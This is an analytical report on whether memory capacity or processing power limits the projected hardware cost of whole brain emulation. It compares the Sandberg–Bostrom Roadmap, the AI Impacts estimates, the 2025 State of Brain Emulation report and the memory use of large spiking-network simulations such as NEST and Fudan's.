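# Memory prices and the projected cost of whole brain emulation

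## What a brain emulation cost projection counts

Whole brain emulation is the idea of running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, turn the scan into a mathematical model, and run the model on a computer. Nobody has yet done this even for a worm. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimated that a human emulation was a few decades away and would need something like an entire data center. Forecasters have long tried to estimate what such hardware would cost and when somebody could afford it. Most track the falling price of processing, but an emulation must also be held in memory, which is priced separately.

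The usual definition of emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report widely known as the Roadmap. It defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory trace or lack it.

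The projections discussed here cover only the machine that runs the finished model. They exclude the cost of scanning the brain and of fitting the model's parameters to experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues leave fitting out of their estimates because its cost varies so much from case to case.

### How much detail

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The signals pass through junctions called synapses, which vary in strength and can change with use. A model's fidelity level is how finely it represents all this, and nobody knows which level is enough. The hope behind emulation is that the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that details below some size don't matter for what happens above it. Computers have this property, so software can emulate an old computer by tracking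 the bits in its memory and ignoring the currents in its circuits.

Sandberg and Bostrom use eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scale that John Fiala proposed at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The two coarsest levels represent the brain as a set of functional modules or a map of connected regions. Emulations at these levels are cheap to run but probably capture little about any one person.

Level 3 models populations of neurons, using an average firing rate to represent each neuron or group and weighted connections to represent the influence of one group on another. The model leaves out individual spikes, and there is some evidence that their timing matters. Certain synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under 5 milliseconds. Fiala thought an emulation of an individual brain would need at least the next level down.

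That next level, level 4, is the spiking network. It models each neuron as a point with no shape. The neuron adds up the input from its synapses, lets some of the charge leak away, and fires a spike and resets when the total crosses a threshold. Each synapse has its own entry in the model, which holds its strength and usually a few variables that rise and fall with activity. Updating the neuron itself takes only about five operations per simulated millisecond in the simplest version.

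Level 5 adds the neuron's shape to the model. A neuron branches like a tree, and the voltage differs from branch to branch, so parts of the tree can do some computing of their own before signals reach the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the tree into short segments, or compartments, each with roughly uniform voltage. It treats each segment's membrane as a capacitor and its ion channels as variable resistors, then solves the equations for all the linked segments together. Modellers commonly make the segments short enough that neighbours differ by about 5% in voltage, which in a densely branched neuron can mean segments of 10 micrometres or less.

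"Multi-compartment" models vary enormously in detail, which affects every estimate of their cost. Zanichelli and colleagues use five compartments per neuron for their moderately complex case, while Sandberg and Bostrom suppose roughly one per synapse, or about ten thousand per neuron. Kuriyama and colleagues ran a large multi-compartment model of a mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (cited in University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, says the model follows ion flows and membrane voltage within many compartments of each cell.

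The levels below that add chemical detail. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites in each compartment, and level 7 adds those of proteins. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, level 9 their positions, level 10 the individual molecules and level 11 their quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would require a level from 4 to 6.

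### Why synapses fill the memory

From level 4 down, the synapses account for nearly all the storage, for the simple reason that there are so many of them. With about 10^11 neurons and between a thousand and ten thousand synapses on each, a human brain has 10^14 to 10^15. The factor of ten is honest uncertainty, since reliable counts for whole brains are hard to come by. One check is available from mouse tissue: the largest volume of mouse cortex that anyone has densely reconstructed contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, or some 4,400 per neuron. (That is cortex, and other regions differ.)

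For each synapse, a program has to store a synaptic state, which consists of the target neuron's identity, a strength, probably a delay, and any variables that change with activity. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or a little under five bytes. If the whole state takes about ten bytes, the synapses need 1 to 10 petabytes in total (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The neurons need about 0.1 petabytes, a tenth to a hundredth as much, even if each gets a generous thousand bytes for its own variables.

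Because synapses far outnumber neurons, storage is very sensitive to how complicated a synapse has to be. One extra byte per neuron adds 100 gigabytes across the brain, while one extra byte per synapse adds between 100,000 and a million gigabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore want to keep the number of variables per synapse low, but they doubt that one is enough. A model that stored only a fixed strength for each synapse would form no new long-term memories, and they think it very likely that a handful of variables is needed to cover the changes that experimenters observe. Detailed compartment models also need more storage as the number of synapses grows, because the number of compartments grows with it.

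### Processing, capacity and bandwidth

A computer that runs an emulation needs enough processing speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Processing speed is how much arithmetic it can do per second, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Memory capacity is how many bytes it can hold. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can move between the memory and the processor.

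Capacity is the number of synapses (or compartments) times the bytes for each. FLOP/s is the number of updates per second times the arithmetic operations in each update, and bandwidth is the same number of updates times the bytes the program accesses in each one. An emulation that runs at a tenth of real time therefore needs a tenth of the FLOP/s and bandwidth, but the same capacity. Researchers already accept slower speeds to reduce the computing power they need. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University, with all 86 billion neurons in simplified form on 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), ran at 1/120 of natural speed, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

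How often a program accesses each synapse depends partly on its design. A time-stepped simulation updates everything at a fixed interval, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives there, which greatly reduces memory traffic when most neurons aren't firing.

This report refers to three kinds of memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of computers. It stores each bit as a small charge that leaks and needs constant refreshing, so it loses its contents when the power goes off. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is DRAM stacked in layers beside a processor. It moves data much faster than ordinary DRAM but costs more per gigabyte. Flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power, but it is much slower to access than DRAM and its cells wear out after a limited number of rewrites.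 This wear matters for an emulation that learns, because it has to rewrite its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that the changing state of a running emulation is stored in DRAM or HBM.

### From a requirement to a year

A projection needs a computing requirement, a budget and a price trend. Sandberg (2014) states the method most clearly, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, and credits its central idea to the philosopher Toby Ord. If C is the required computing power, B is the budget, and M(t) is the computing power that one dollar buys in year t, the hardware becomes affordable in the year when M(t) × B reaches C.

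If the price falls at a steady exponential rate, one number describes the trend: the tenfold time, meaning the years a price takes to fall to a tenth. (Sandberg and Bostrom call it the decade time.) The waiting time is then

years to wait = tenfold time × log10(C ÷ what the budget buys today)

If the requirement is a thousand times what the budget buys today and the tenfold time is five years, the wait is fifteen years. Raising the requirement another tenfold adds five years, and raising the budget from a million dollars to a billion removes fifteen. The logarithm makes such projections possible because it turns large errors in C into tolerable errors in the date, but it doesn't do the same for errors in the trend. Sandberg drew 100,000 random scenarios, with budgets between a million and a billion dollars, and took the arrival date in each as the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning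 and neuroscience. The median arrival was 2064 with an S-shaped curve fitted to past computing prices (among the scenarios where emulation arrives at all), and 2115 with a plain exponential fitted to the same data.

Researchers still use trend projections. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025) extrapolates trends in supercomputer performance and brain measurement, and projects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034 and of a whole human brain after 2044.

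### Two ways to add up the bill

Putting memory into the calculation means deciding how somebody would buy it. If processing and memory are for sale separately, in whatever proportion the model needs, then

cost = (price per FLOP/s × FLOP/s needed) + (price per gigabyte × gigabytes needed)

If memory and processing prices fall at the same rate, a projection that leaves out memory gives a date that is too early by log10(1 + memory bill ÷ processing bill) times the time prices take to fall tenfold. If memory costs a tenth as much as processing, the error is about 4% of that time. If it costs nine times as much, the error is the full time. If processing gets cheaper faster than memory, the ratio between the bills grows every year, so an error that was small when the projection was made can become large.

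In practice the fast machines of today consist of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that come with a fixed amount of HBM attached. The buyer can't order more memory without ordering more processors. So

number of chips = the largest of the numbers needed for FLOP/s, for capacity and for bandwidth

and the cost is that number times the price of a chip. The mouse brain is a case where this bites. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU can supply, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory (1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes), when that GPU holds 288 gigabytes. Capacity alone therefore calls for four to seven chips.

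A toy example with invented prices shows how the formulas differ. In it, processing costs $10 per teraFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) and memory costs $2 per gigabyte. A chip costs $1,200, the sum of its parts, so HBM carries no premium.

| | Model needs | One chip supplies | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 1,000 teraFLOP/s | 100 teraFLOP/s | 10 |
| Capacity | 10,000 GB | 100 GB | 100 |
| Bandwidth | 200,000 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 50 |

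Bought separately, the processing costs $10,000 and the memory $20,000, for a total of $30,000. Bought as accelerators, the same model needs 100 chips and costs $120,000. The extra $90,000 pays for idle processors that come attached to the memory. Counting only FLOP/s would give a cost of $10,000 for separate parts, or $12,000 for ten accelerator chips. If costs fall tenfold every five years, these underestimates put the projected date about two and a half years too early for separate parts and five years too early for accelerators.

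A higher bandwidth requirement could still change this result. The table assumes that the program moves the equivalent of its whole memory 20 times a second. A time-stepped version that did so 1,000 times a second would need 2,500 chips and cost $3 million, and most of the processing power and memory capacity would go unused. The separate-purchase formula has no term for bandwidth, so it is a fair guide only if ordinary memory is fast enough. Neither formula includes electricity, buildings or the links between chips, and the links can also be a serious bottleneck.

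Sandberg's model counts only processing. He explains in a footnote that the storage requirement at any given level is "very likely fulfilled many years before" the processing requirement, and adds that a more elaborate model could separate the two. The simplification is reasonable if memory is cheap and plentiful by the time the processors are ready. If it isn't, a projection that tracks only FLOP/s could understate the cost.

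## The view that processing power is the limit

People who hold this view accept that an emulation needs an enormous memory, but they expect that memory to become affordable years before anyone can afford enough processing to run a human brain in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the case in 2008. They thought that within the foreseeable future a large computing system could hold a brain's full connectivity in working memory, or even a compartment model with several variables per compartment. They considered real-time speed "a more serious computational problem". They named raw computing power and money for scanning facilities, but not memory, as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations.

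### The Roadmap's two tables

The claim rests on a pair of tables, one for storage and one for processing. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom counted the things a model has to represent, worked out the memory and FLOP/s from that count, and extended past price trends to the year when a million dollars would buy that much. Processing has two dates, because they used one trend for supercomputers and a slower one for commodity machines. These are their forecasts for levels 3 to 7:

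| Level | Items stored | Bytes each | Memory (TB) | Memory affordable | FLOP/s | Processing affordable (supercomputer) | Processing affordable (commodity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 5 | 50 | already in 2008 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 8 | 8,000 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^16 variables (10 in each of 10^15 compartments) | 1 | 10,000 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
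| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 variables (100 in each of 10^16 compartments) | 1 | 10^6 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 variables (1,000 in each of 10^16 compartments) | 1 | 10^7 | 2034 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |

Under the commodity estimate, processing becomes affordable after memory at every level, 23 years later for a spiking network and about 50 to 60 years later at finer levels. The gaps are smaller under the supercomputer estimate. Memory and processing for a spiking network both become affordable in 2019, though in fact a million dollars bought neither that year. At level 5 and finer, memory comes first by 14 or 15 years. The case that memory becomes affordable first is therefore weakest for spiking networks and strong for finer levels.

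Most of the difference arises between levels 4 and 5. Memory hardly grows, because level 4 stores eight bytes per synapse and level 5 stores ten one-byte variables per compartment. The processing requirement grows ten-thousandfold in the printed totals. Each compartment takes about a thousand operations, compared with ten for a synapse, and the time step shrinks from a millisecond to a tenth of a millisecond.

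Those printed totals don't match the factors in the table. At level 4, the factors (10^15 connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. At level 5, the table gives a thousand operations per compartment per millisecond, which makes the total 10^21, a tenth of the printed figure. With both corrections, the processing requirement rises only a hundredfold from level 4 to level 5, though processing at level 5 still arrives about a decade after memory. The storage table has a smaller error. It allows four bytes for a synapse's target, which can identify only 4.3 billion neurons, and a brain has about twenty times as many. A fifth byte would add 1,000 terabytes of storage and about three months to the projected date.

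Sandberg and Bostrom called their counts order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", but pointed out that a tenfold error in complexity moves a date by only about five years. That is a good defence of the gap at level 5 and below, where reversing the order would take several such errors in the same direction, but a single one would reverse it for a spiking network.

### The price trends behind the dates

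Most of the trends come from John McCallum's collections of historical prices for processors, memory and disks, which Sandberg and Bostrom adjusted for inflation. For supercomputers they used the Top500, a regularly updated list of the world's 500 fastest machines. The fits gave very different rates of progress:

| What the trend tracks | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|
| Working memory (RAM) per dollar | 4.8 |
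| Commodity processors, instructions per second per dollar | 5.6 |
| The same, converted to FLOP/s per dollar | 6.4 |
| Measured FLOP/s per dollar on a standard benchmark | 7.7 |
| Top500 supercomputers, FLOP/s | 3.7 |
| The 500th machine on that list, FLOP/s | 3.9 |
| Disk storage per dollar, since 1980 | 3.5 |
| RAM access time | 18.9 |
| Disk access time | 29.3 |

If processing follows the commodity trend, memory gets cheaper faster than processing, and its lead grows every year. If processing follows the supercomputer trend, processing gets cheaper faster. Memory is still ahead at first, because an emulation needs relatively little of it, but processing slowly catches up. The view that processing power is the limit therefore depends a good deal on which trend one believes, and both trends have problems.

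The 3.7-year figure describes how fast the speed of machines on the Top500 list grew between 1993 and 2008. The list has no prices, so Sandberg and Bostrom based speed per dollar on one machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which reached about 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 for roughly $100 million. They then assumed that speed per dollar would rise as fast as speed on the list had. But they also thought speed had grown so fast partly because each machine had more and more processors. Extra processors cost money, so speed per dollar probably rose more slowly than speed.

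The 6.4-year figure comes from a conversion. McCallum's data record instructions per second, and in Sandberg and Bostrom's fit FLOP/s grew a little more slowly than instructions, so they stretched 5.6 years to 6.4. The direct measurements, which were noisier, gave 7.7. On the other hand, the commodity trend had sped up. When they fitted 20-year stretches separately, the tenfold times clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slow patch in the 1970s and 1980s and the fast one most recent. At 3.5 years, commodity processing was already outpacing memory's long-run average when they wrote. (They fitted memory with a single line and described its growth as neatly exponential.)

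### The tie in 2019

The tie for spiking networks probably comes from mismatched budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom label the supercomputer dates as the years when a million dollars would buy enough processing power, but the dates fit the whole Roadrunner supercomputer, which cost a hundred times as much. For a billion-dollar project, they say to subtract 11.1 years from these dates, which moves the spiking network from 2019 to 2008. But a billion dollars in 2008 would have bought ten Roadrunners, or about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the requirement.

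The price formula in their appendix, applied to a million dollars, gives about 2026 for a spiking network and 2041 for electrophysiology. The commodity dates do fit a million dollars. The storage dates roughly fit it too, and imply a memory price of $20 to $25 per gigabyte in 2008. With the budgets matched, memory becomes affordable about seven years before processing even at the spiking level, so the processing view is stronger than they made it look.

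GPUs could weaken the case that processing power is the limit. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a gigaFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s) for about 20 cents. If they did, and if an emulation could run on them, a million dollars bought 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. On the 3.7-year trend, it would then buy enough processing power for a spiking network around 2016, three years before it bought enough memory. Enough processing power for electrophysiology (level 5) would still not arrive until about 2031, twelve years after the memory. Which comes first for a spiking network therefore depends on what kind of chip can run the model, while for electrophysiology memory comes first either way.

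The one problem Sandberg and Bostrom saw with memory was its speed. Capacity per dollar was rising tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took almost 19 years to improve tenfold, so a full pass over memory would take longer and longer. They proposed using many modest processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones.

Sandberg and Bostrom returned to this when they discussed heat, which Erik DeBenedictis had identified in a 2004 study as the main limit on massively parallel computers beyond the next ten or twenty years. Machines that are mostly memory can stay dense and cool, but they doubted that emulation would benefit, because an emulation has to update most of its variables at every time step, so storage is unlikely to dominate the machine. That is a fair argument that the processors will be busy, but it also implies that nearly the whole memory has to move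 to the processors and back at every step. This makes bandwidth a bigger concern than their tables suggest, since those cover only capacity and FLOP/s.

### Storage in the Monte Carlo model

Sandberg took the processing requirements for his 2014 model from the Roadmap. For each scenario, the model draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. That level determines the FLOP/s required. The model then draws a budget, with every tenfold range equally likely.

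To project computing prices, Sandberg drew random samples from historical data compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee and fitted an S-shaped curve to each, so every scenario has its own rate of progress and its own ceiling. He assumed that serious research on scanning begins sometime in the next 30 years and takes around ten more to succeed. The neuroscience begins at the same time, but he gave its duration a much wider spread because he saw no good way to estimate it.

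In version 1.2 of the paper, half of the successful scenarios fall between 2053 and 2080, with a median of 2064, and only 2.4% come before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, the hardware never becomes good enough.

So processing is the limit slightly more often than not, but this result depends on the price data. Earlier versions of the paper used a different price history, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. In those versions, the median date was 2059 and hardware was the last requirement met in only 32% of cases, but 51% of scenarios never reached emulation. Sandberg called the shares highly dependent on the model. Some researchers now think hardware of any kind isn't the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and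 colleagues, identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier.

The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the S-curve makes computing costs reach a floor by about 2040. He found it "crazy implausible" that they would then never fall again. The plain exponential in version 1.2 has no floor, but it gives later dates because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000.

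Sandberg explains in footnote 9 that he left storage out because he expected enough of it to be available well before enough processing power. He adds that a model with both would have to estimate how closely their future progress is correlated. He gives no separate evidence about memory, so the assumption depends on the accuracy of the Roadmap's tables. The assumption fits most of his scenarios, because the bell curve peaks where those tables show memory arriving 14 to 49 years before processing power. But if the peak is exactly at level 5, roughly three in ten draws fall at level 4 or coarser, where memory's lead is less certain.

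Including storage could have delayed some dates but not brought any forward, because each scenario's date already depends on the last component to become available. Delays would have been most likely in the cheap, early scenarios with coarse models.

### Pricing the brain's contents as disk storage

In April 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how soon advanced AI might arrive, published the first of its own estimates that year, which counted the cost of processing but not memory. Grace (2015) took the Roadmap's processing requirements for levels 4, 5 and 6 and priced them at about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. She had found that FLOP/s were getting ten times cheaper roughly every four years. At that rate, the machines would fall to $100 an hour, where they might compete with a well-paid human, in 2027, 2043 and 2055 respectively.

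Three months later, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) included storage as one of three separate measures for estimating the price of hardware equivalent to a brain. The estimate for processing ranged from $100,000 to $3 × 10^16, because the group accepted requirements from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The estimate for communication, measured by how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network, was between $200 million and $7 billion. Storage was between $300 and $3,000. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* compared the communication and storage estimates and put storage at between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of the brain's computation.

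On those numbers memory seems negligible, but they depend on two choices. The first is how much to store. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* settled on 10 to 100 terabytes, following a 2012 article by Forrest Wickman, who reported this as the common view among computational neuroscientists. The arithmetic behind that range allows one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, which covers only the memories stored in the synapses. The Roadmap allows eight bytes, to cover the rest of the synaptic state as well, and counts ten times as many synapses. AI Impacts' own count of 180 to 320 trillion synapses would have given 180 to 320 terabytes at one byte each, but the group kept the lower range because it was the common view.

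The second choice is which kind of memory to price. AI Impacts distinguished primary memory such as RAM, which a computer uses constantly, from secondary memory, which is slower but holds more. It priced the brain's contents as secondary memory, at $30 per terabyte. That is sensible for an archived brain, whose data can stay on a disk, but a brain running in real time has to access its synapse data far more often than a disk allows.

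If RAM had kept to the Roadmap's trend, the 8,000 terabytes of working memory for a spiking network would have cost around $6 million in 2015, two thousand times AI Impacts' upper figure. Processing would still have cost far more. At AI Impacts' price of $3 per gigaFLOP/s, the 10^18 FLOP/s for the same network would have cost $3 billion, and the memory would have added 0.2%. A much lower processing requirement or a memory price well above the trend could change this result. At the bottom of AI Impacts' processing range, $6 million of memory would have cost sixty times as much as the processors. But that processing figure matches an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the image processing in the retina, and his machine needn't store every synapse.

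Disk prices make more sense given what AI Impacts wanted them for. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that the group prepared the storage figures for Hanson, who was finishing *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulated people. He wanted to know how slowly the slowest of them would run. Slowing an emulation down reduces its processing cost but not its memory cost, so slowing it further saves little once the two are about equal. Using AI Impacts' prices, Hanson estimated that this point lies between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth.

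He assumed that the ratio between the two prices would stay roughly constant for decades, because both had been falling at similar rates. Disk prices already provided some evidence against this. AI Impacts (2015) found that they had fallen tenfold every 4.6 years in the long run, but had hardly moved since 2011.

At a ten-billionth of human speed, a one-millisecond step of the simulation takes almost four months, so disks can easily supply the data in time. In real time, the same step has to finish in a millisecond. The $300 to $3,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate for storing a brain's contents or running them extremely slowly, but it leaves out most of the memory cost of a working emulation.

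## The view that memory capacity is the limit

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reverses the Roadmap's order. It ranks memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data can move between chips) ahead of raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains the size of a mouse's or larger. It bases this on estimates of what each brain needs and on the experience of groups that have run very large simulations.

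### What the estimates count

| Organism | Neurons | Memory | Processing (FLOP/s) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | fits in one GPU | within one GPU's reach | one GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | fits in one GPU | within one GPU's reach | one GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2 TB | 5–10 × 10^15 | a small GPU cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000–3,000 TB | about 10^19 | a cluster like xAI's Colossus |

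Zanichelli and colleagues used two models. The simpler one uses the point neurons of level 4. The other gives each neuron five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Both assume 16-bit arithmetic and 32-bit variables. Neither includes long-term plasticity, so an emulation based on either couldn't form new memories. The models aren't meant as upper bounds, since a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

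The human memory figure looks low. Storing one 32-bit (four-byte) variable for each of 10^15 synapses already takes 4,000 TB, so the estimate must be based on a synapse count near the bottom of the usual range. It also covers only the variables that change as the model runs, but a working program also has to record where each synapse leads. Adding another four-byte variable per synapse for long-term learning would take between 400 and 4,000 TB more.

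The processing figure, by contrast, is high because it is for a time-stepped simulation. Event-driven synapses reduce the requirement by roughly two orders of magnitude, to about 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain, but leave the memory requirement unchanged. The mouse figure of 10^14 FLOP/s quoted earlier is 50 to 100 times lower than the one in the table, which would fit a saving of this kind.

Memory is therefore the scarcer input on a machine like El Capitan only if the synapses are event-driven. This American supercomputer has 5,400 TB of HBM and a speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It could already hold the human model with room to spare, but it falls short of 10^19 FLOP/s, at least in the 64-bit arithmetic used for its speed rating (16-bit arithmetic runs several times faster). Emulations may well end up using event-driven synapses, but few GPU frameworks support them yet, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons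 change continuously and don't suit them, and they save less computation in dense networks that fire a lot.

The other general argument is that supercomputers' memory has grown more slowly than their processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 TB of memory in 2004 and ran at 41 teraFLOP/s. El Capitan has about 540 times the memory and 42,400 times the speed, so memory per unit of processing fell nearly eightyfold. Data movement has also lagged. Over two decades, peak processing speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6 times and interconnect bandwidth 1.4 times in the same interval. This explains why a neuroscientist who borrows time on a supercomputer tends to run out of memory first. It is weaker evidence about cost, because the laboratories that ordered these machines chose the ratio of memory to processing speed to suit other work.

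### The largest runs so far

Most of the measurements come from NEST, an open-source program for simulating networks of spiking neurons. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes using NEST to fill the memory of the K computer in Kobe, Japan. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) reports runs of a redesigned version on the same machine. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fudan University simulation, the only one here with as many neurons as a human brain, and surveys earlier attempts.

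| Run | Machine | Neurons (billions) | Synapses (trillions) | Memory (TB) | Bytes per synapse | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's C2, 2009 | 147,456 processors | 1.6 | about 9 | 144 | 16 | 643 per Hz of average firing |
| NEST, 2014 | K, 82,944 nodes | 1.86 | 11.1 | 1,070 | 96 | 2,482 |
| NEST, 2018 | K, 82,944 nodes | 1.51 | 16.8 | about 900 | about 53 | about 300, for a third as many neurons on another machine |
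| Igarashi's cortex model | K, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 | 24.5 | up to 1,016 | at most 41 | 322 |
| Fudan | 14,012 GPUs | 86 | 47.8 | 224 (HBM) | at most 4.7 | 65 to 119 |

Bytes per synapse is the memory divided by the number of synapses, except for C2, where Kunkel and colleagues give the figure. "At most" marks figures calculated from all the installed memory, whether or not the model filled it. The figure for the 2018 run follows from a remark by Jordan and colleagues that the network could have grown by about 20% before memory ran out.

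Memory limited the size of the 2014 network. To reach 1.86 billion neurons, Kunkel and colleagues cut the synapses per neuron to 6,000, from 11,250 in their other tests. Memory also limited the Fudan model. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes, which had to hold about 6.1 million neurons and their incoming connections. (The published figure is up to 61.3 million, probably a misplaced decimal point, since that many wouldn't fit.) Memory was also a constraint in smaller tests by Lu and colleagues, where raising the inputs per neuron from 100 to 1,000 in a network of 1.5 billion neurons increased the number of GPUs from 100 to 1,000.

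The Fudan model has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, but somewhere between a twentieth and a half as many synapses. It gives neurons in the cortex about 1,000 inputs each and those in the cerebellum about 100. A companion paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), attributes the shortfall to the bandwidth of communication and memory access. The model also leaves out synaptic delays and learning. From their experiments, Lu, Du and colleagues expect ten times as many synapses to need about nine times as much hardware, or about 126,000 GPUs of the same kind.

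Neuron counts also give a misleading comparison between the 2014 NEST run and a human-scale cerebellum that another group fitted onto the K computer. The cerebellum model had 68 billion neurons to NEST's 1.86 billion, but it would have about half as many synapses, because Lu and colleagues estimate only 85 synapses per neuron in the cerebellum.

### Where the bytes go

Ninety-six bytes is far more than the eight that the Roadmap allowed for a synapse. Most of the difference is the cost of finding the synapse. Kunkel and colleagues built a mathematical model of NEST's memory use and list the size of each component, which allows a rough reconstruction of the 2014 run:

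| What is stored | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|
| Strength (a 64-bit number) | 8 |
| Delay and type of synapse | 4 |
| Target neuron | 2 |
| Record of recent activity, for learning (8 bytes, on 64% of synapses) | 5 |
| Padding, to line the data up in memory | 2 |
| Container that holds the synapse | 24 |
| Lookup tables that show which neurons have targets where | about 37 |
| Communication buffers and the program itself | about 5 |
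| Unexplained | about 9 |
| Total | 96 |

Only about 21 of the 96 bytes describe the synapse. Two of those identify the target neuron, which is enough because NEST stores each synapse on the same thread (a stream of work on one processor core) as its target, and each thread handles only a few thousand neurons. The overhead comes from having 663,552 threads. A neuron with 6,000 outgoing synapses has targets on fewer than 1% of them, and rarely more than one on the same thread, so nearly every synapse needs its own container. Each thread also keeps a table covering all 1.86 billion neurons, although almost none of them have a target there. These tables take up nearly 5 of the roughly 13 gigabytes in use on each node.

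A laptop test supports this reading. The same version of NEST ran 11,250 neurons with 6,000 synapses each on a single core in 3.11 gigabytes, or 46 bytes per synapse. Spreading the work over the K computer roughly doubled the memory needed per synapse. In the previous version of the software, a synapse at that scale took 48 bytes and the structure around it another 136. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* had put the K computer's limit at 10^8 neurons and 10^12 synapses with the older code. Kunkel and colleagues fitted five times as many neurons onto the same number of cores just by changing how the program stored them.

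Jordan and colleagues then removed the lookup tables. In their version, the sending side stores an eight-byte address for each outgoing connection, and the receiving side stores a list of where its connections came from. This reduced the total to about 53 bytes, even though each learning synapse grew by eight bytes to store the time of the last spike. Users can delete the list of origins once the network is built, but they can then no longer query or change the wiring.

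Other programs need much less memory. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) describes a simulator that needed about two and a half times less memory than NEST for the same 4.4 billion synapses, because it stores neuron identities in four bytes and strengths in two. *CORTEX* (2024) reports a large advantage over NEST in memory and speed for a simulator built for Fugaku, the K computer's successor, even though it keeps every number at 64 bits. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) covers chips that keep all their memory beside the cores. It budgets seven bytes per synapse: four for the strength, one for the delay and two for the target. The tables for finding the synapses take additional memory.

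The Fudan figure of 4.7 bytes per synapse is harder to interpret. It equals 37.5 bits, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37, so almost nothing is left for the strength and type that the program also stores. Some of the data may be shared or compressed, or may be held in the host computers' ordinary DRAM. The cluster had twice as much DRAM as HBM, so counting both raises the upper limit to 14 bytes. The safest conclusion is that a simplified synapse, without delay or learning, can take up very little memory.

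A human brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 700 to 7,000 TB at 7 bytes per synapse, or 5,300 to 53,000 TB at 53 bytes. Jordan and colleagues estimated 1,600 TB for the human cortex, allowing two 64-bit numbers for each of 10^14 synapses. That is about a third of what their own program would have used. The 1,000 to 3,000 TB in the 2025 estimates is therefore attainable only with memory-efficient software and a low synapse count.

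### The interconnect

Brain simulations put a heavy load on the interconnect because many of the connections are long. In a simulation of airflow or heat, each piece of the model mostly affects its neighbours, so a programmer can put neighbours on the same chip. About half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from outside its vicinity, from all over the brain. Each spike is a small message, but it may have to reach thousands of places within about a millisecond.

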